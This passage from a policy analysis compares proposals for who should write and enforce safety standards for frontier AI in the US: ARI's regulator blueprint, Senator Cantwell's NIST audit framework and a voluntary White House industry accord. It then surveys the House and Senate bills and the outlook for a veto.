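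The comparison with AI fails in three ways, and each makes the AI regulator's job harder. Banks have records of millions of loans, so researchers could compare predicted defaults with real ones, but nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes. Capital also protects a bank against losses that nobody foresaw, and AI safety has no equally general protection. Bank regulators could base a floor on a standard calculation, but frontier AI has no agreed test to use for one.

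### Three answers to who should draft

| Proposal | Who writes the standards | Who checks | Consequences of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI's blueprint | A federal regulator | Federal examiners, perhaps joined later by accredited private firms | Penalties under federal law |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST, with other agencies | Government and independent testers and auditors | Undecided |
| White House accord | The companies, together | Internal teams and an external auditor | None |

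ARI's blueprint is based on the argument for accountable public bodies, and it addresses the weakness exposed in banking. Developers would still write safety frameworks, but a regulator would set minimum standards for them and update those standards on a fixed cycle. Examiners would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. Private firms could eventually help check compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy. Illinois's auditors won't have to judge adequacy.

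The blueprint would cover any developer that has trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. This would include some companies that SB 53 exempts because their revenue is below $500 million. The blueprint also tries to protect the examiners' independence. Developers would pay private firms through a fund that the regulator runs, no firm could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and examiners who move to the companies they examine would face restrictions.

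ARI doesn't estimate what this would cost. If the government needed 20 examiners for each of five developers, at $300,000 a year each including overheads, they would cost $30 million a year, three times the budget of NIST's testing centre. ARI models the examiners on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. The regulator would also have to compete with AI companies for staff, as bank supervisors do with banks.

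The rule that each new set of standards must protect the public at least as well as the last would stop companies from lobbying to weaken the standards gradually, but it could also preserve useless tests. A regulator that wanted to drop one would have to show that the public was no less safe without it. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That may be long enough to build a competent regulator, but the standards would have to change many times before then.

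Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her framework on 7 October 2026. She also relies on the argument for accountable bodies and on the claim that government has its own experts. According to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write enforceable standards, and developers couldn't release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. MeriTalk reports that developers would also have to give qualified testers the access they need. This would make evaluators less dependent on companies' goodwill.

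The framework has no legislative text, and the aide told Roll Call that the means of enforcement would emerge in negotiations. Earlier in 2026, Cantwell co-sponsored a bill to have NIST's AI centre write voluntary standards, so she has moved somewhat towards mandatory rules.

Giving NIST this task could change the agency. NIST mostly writes guidance that organisations choose to follow, and its AI centre is industry's main government contact for AI testing, as Edwards describes in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). A company may tell such a partner things it wouldn't tell an agency whose standards could block a product. The White House's influence over the centre would also matter much more. A compulsory audit before each release would cause delays, and a developer that updates its models every few weeks would need to know which updates count as a new model.

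The argument for letting companies lead the drafting is that they have the expertise and that having a shared standard soon is valuable. Its clearest expression is the accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or which standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

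Trump expects the companies to police each other, as Scribner, Mills and Curi report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, called the arrangement "grading each other's homework" and considered it better than each company grading only its own. It probably is, because rivals know enough to spot a weak test and have a motive to point it out. But they also share an interest in easy tests, and smaller developers and the public have no part in the grading.

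Company-led drafting costs taxpayers almost nothing, but the public would bear most of the harm from a bad standard. Brundage's proposal would reduce this problem by having the federal government fine companies that violate the standards, which an industry body might write. He also wants insurers, investors and customers to demand good standards independently, so that nobody could weaken them by influencing one body. The fines would give companies a reason to follow the standards, but also a reason to write lenient ones if they control the drafting body.

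The accord could later gain legal force, as its text suggests that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). California did something similar with companies' existing frameworks, so the standards the six companies set now could shape a future federal law.

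### What Congress has done

Congress hasn't chosen among these approaches. The June House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have required large developers to publish frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. But the federal centre would have written only voluntary standards, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. So companies would have kept control of the content of their frameworks, as under SB 53.

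Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only frontier developers, on 23 July. It includes independent audits and incident reports, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. It would also bar states from adding new obligations in the areas it covers. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of November.

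Senate negotiators tried another approach, in which developers would have to show that they took "reasonable" steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could have demanded proof and sent in government auditors (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Nobody outside the talks knew what would count as reasonable. Officials or judges would have had to decide, and so would have set the standard themselves. The talks had stalled by 29 September, as Everett and Gold report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

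Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee. Several leading ideas in Congress resemble hers, including federal safety standards and continuous independent evaluation. But lawmakers still disagree about what a final bill should include and whether it should override state laws, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

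Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, based on the seat counts in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).
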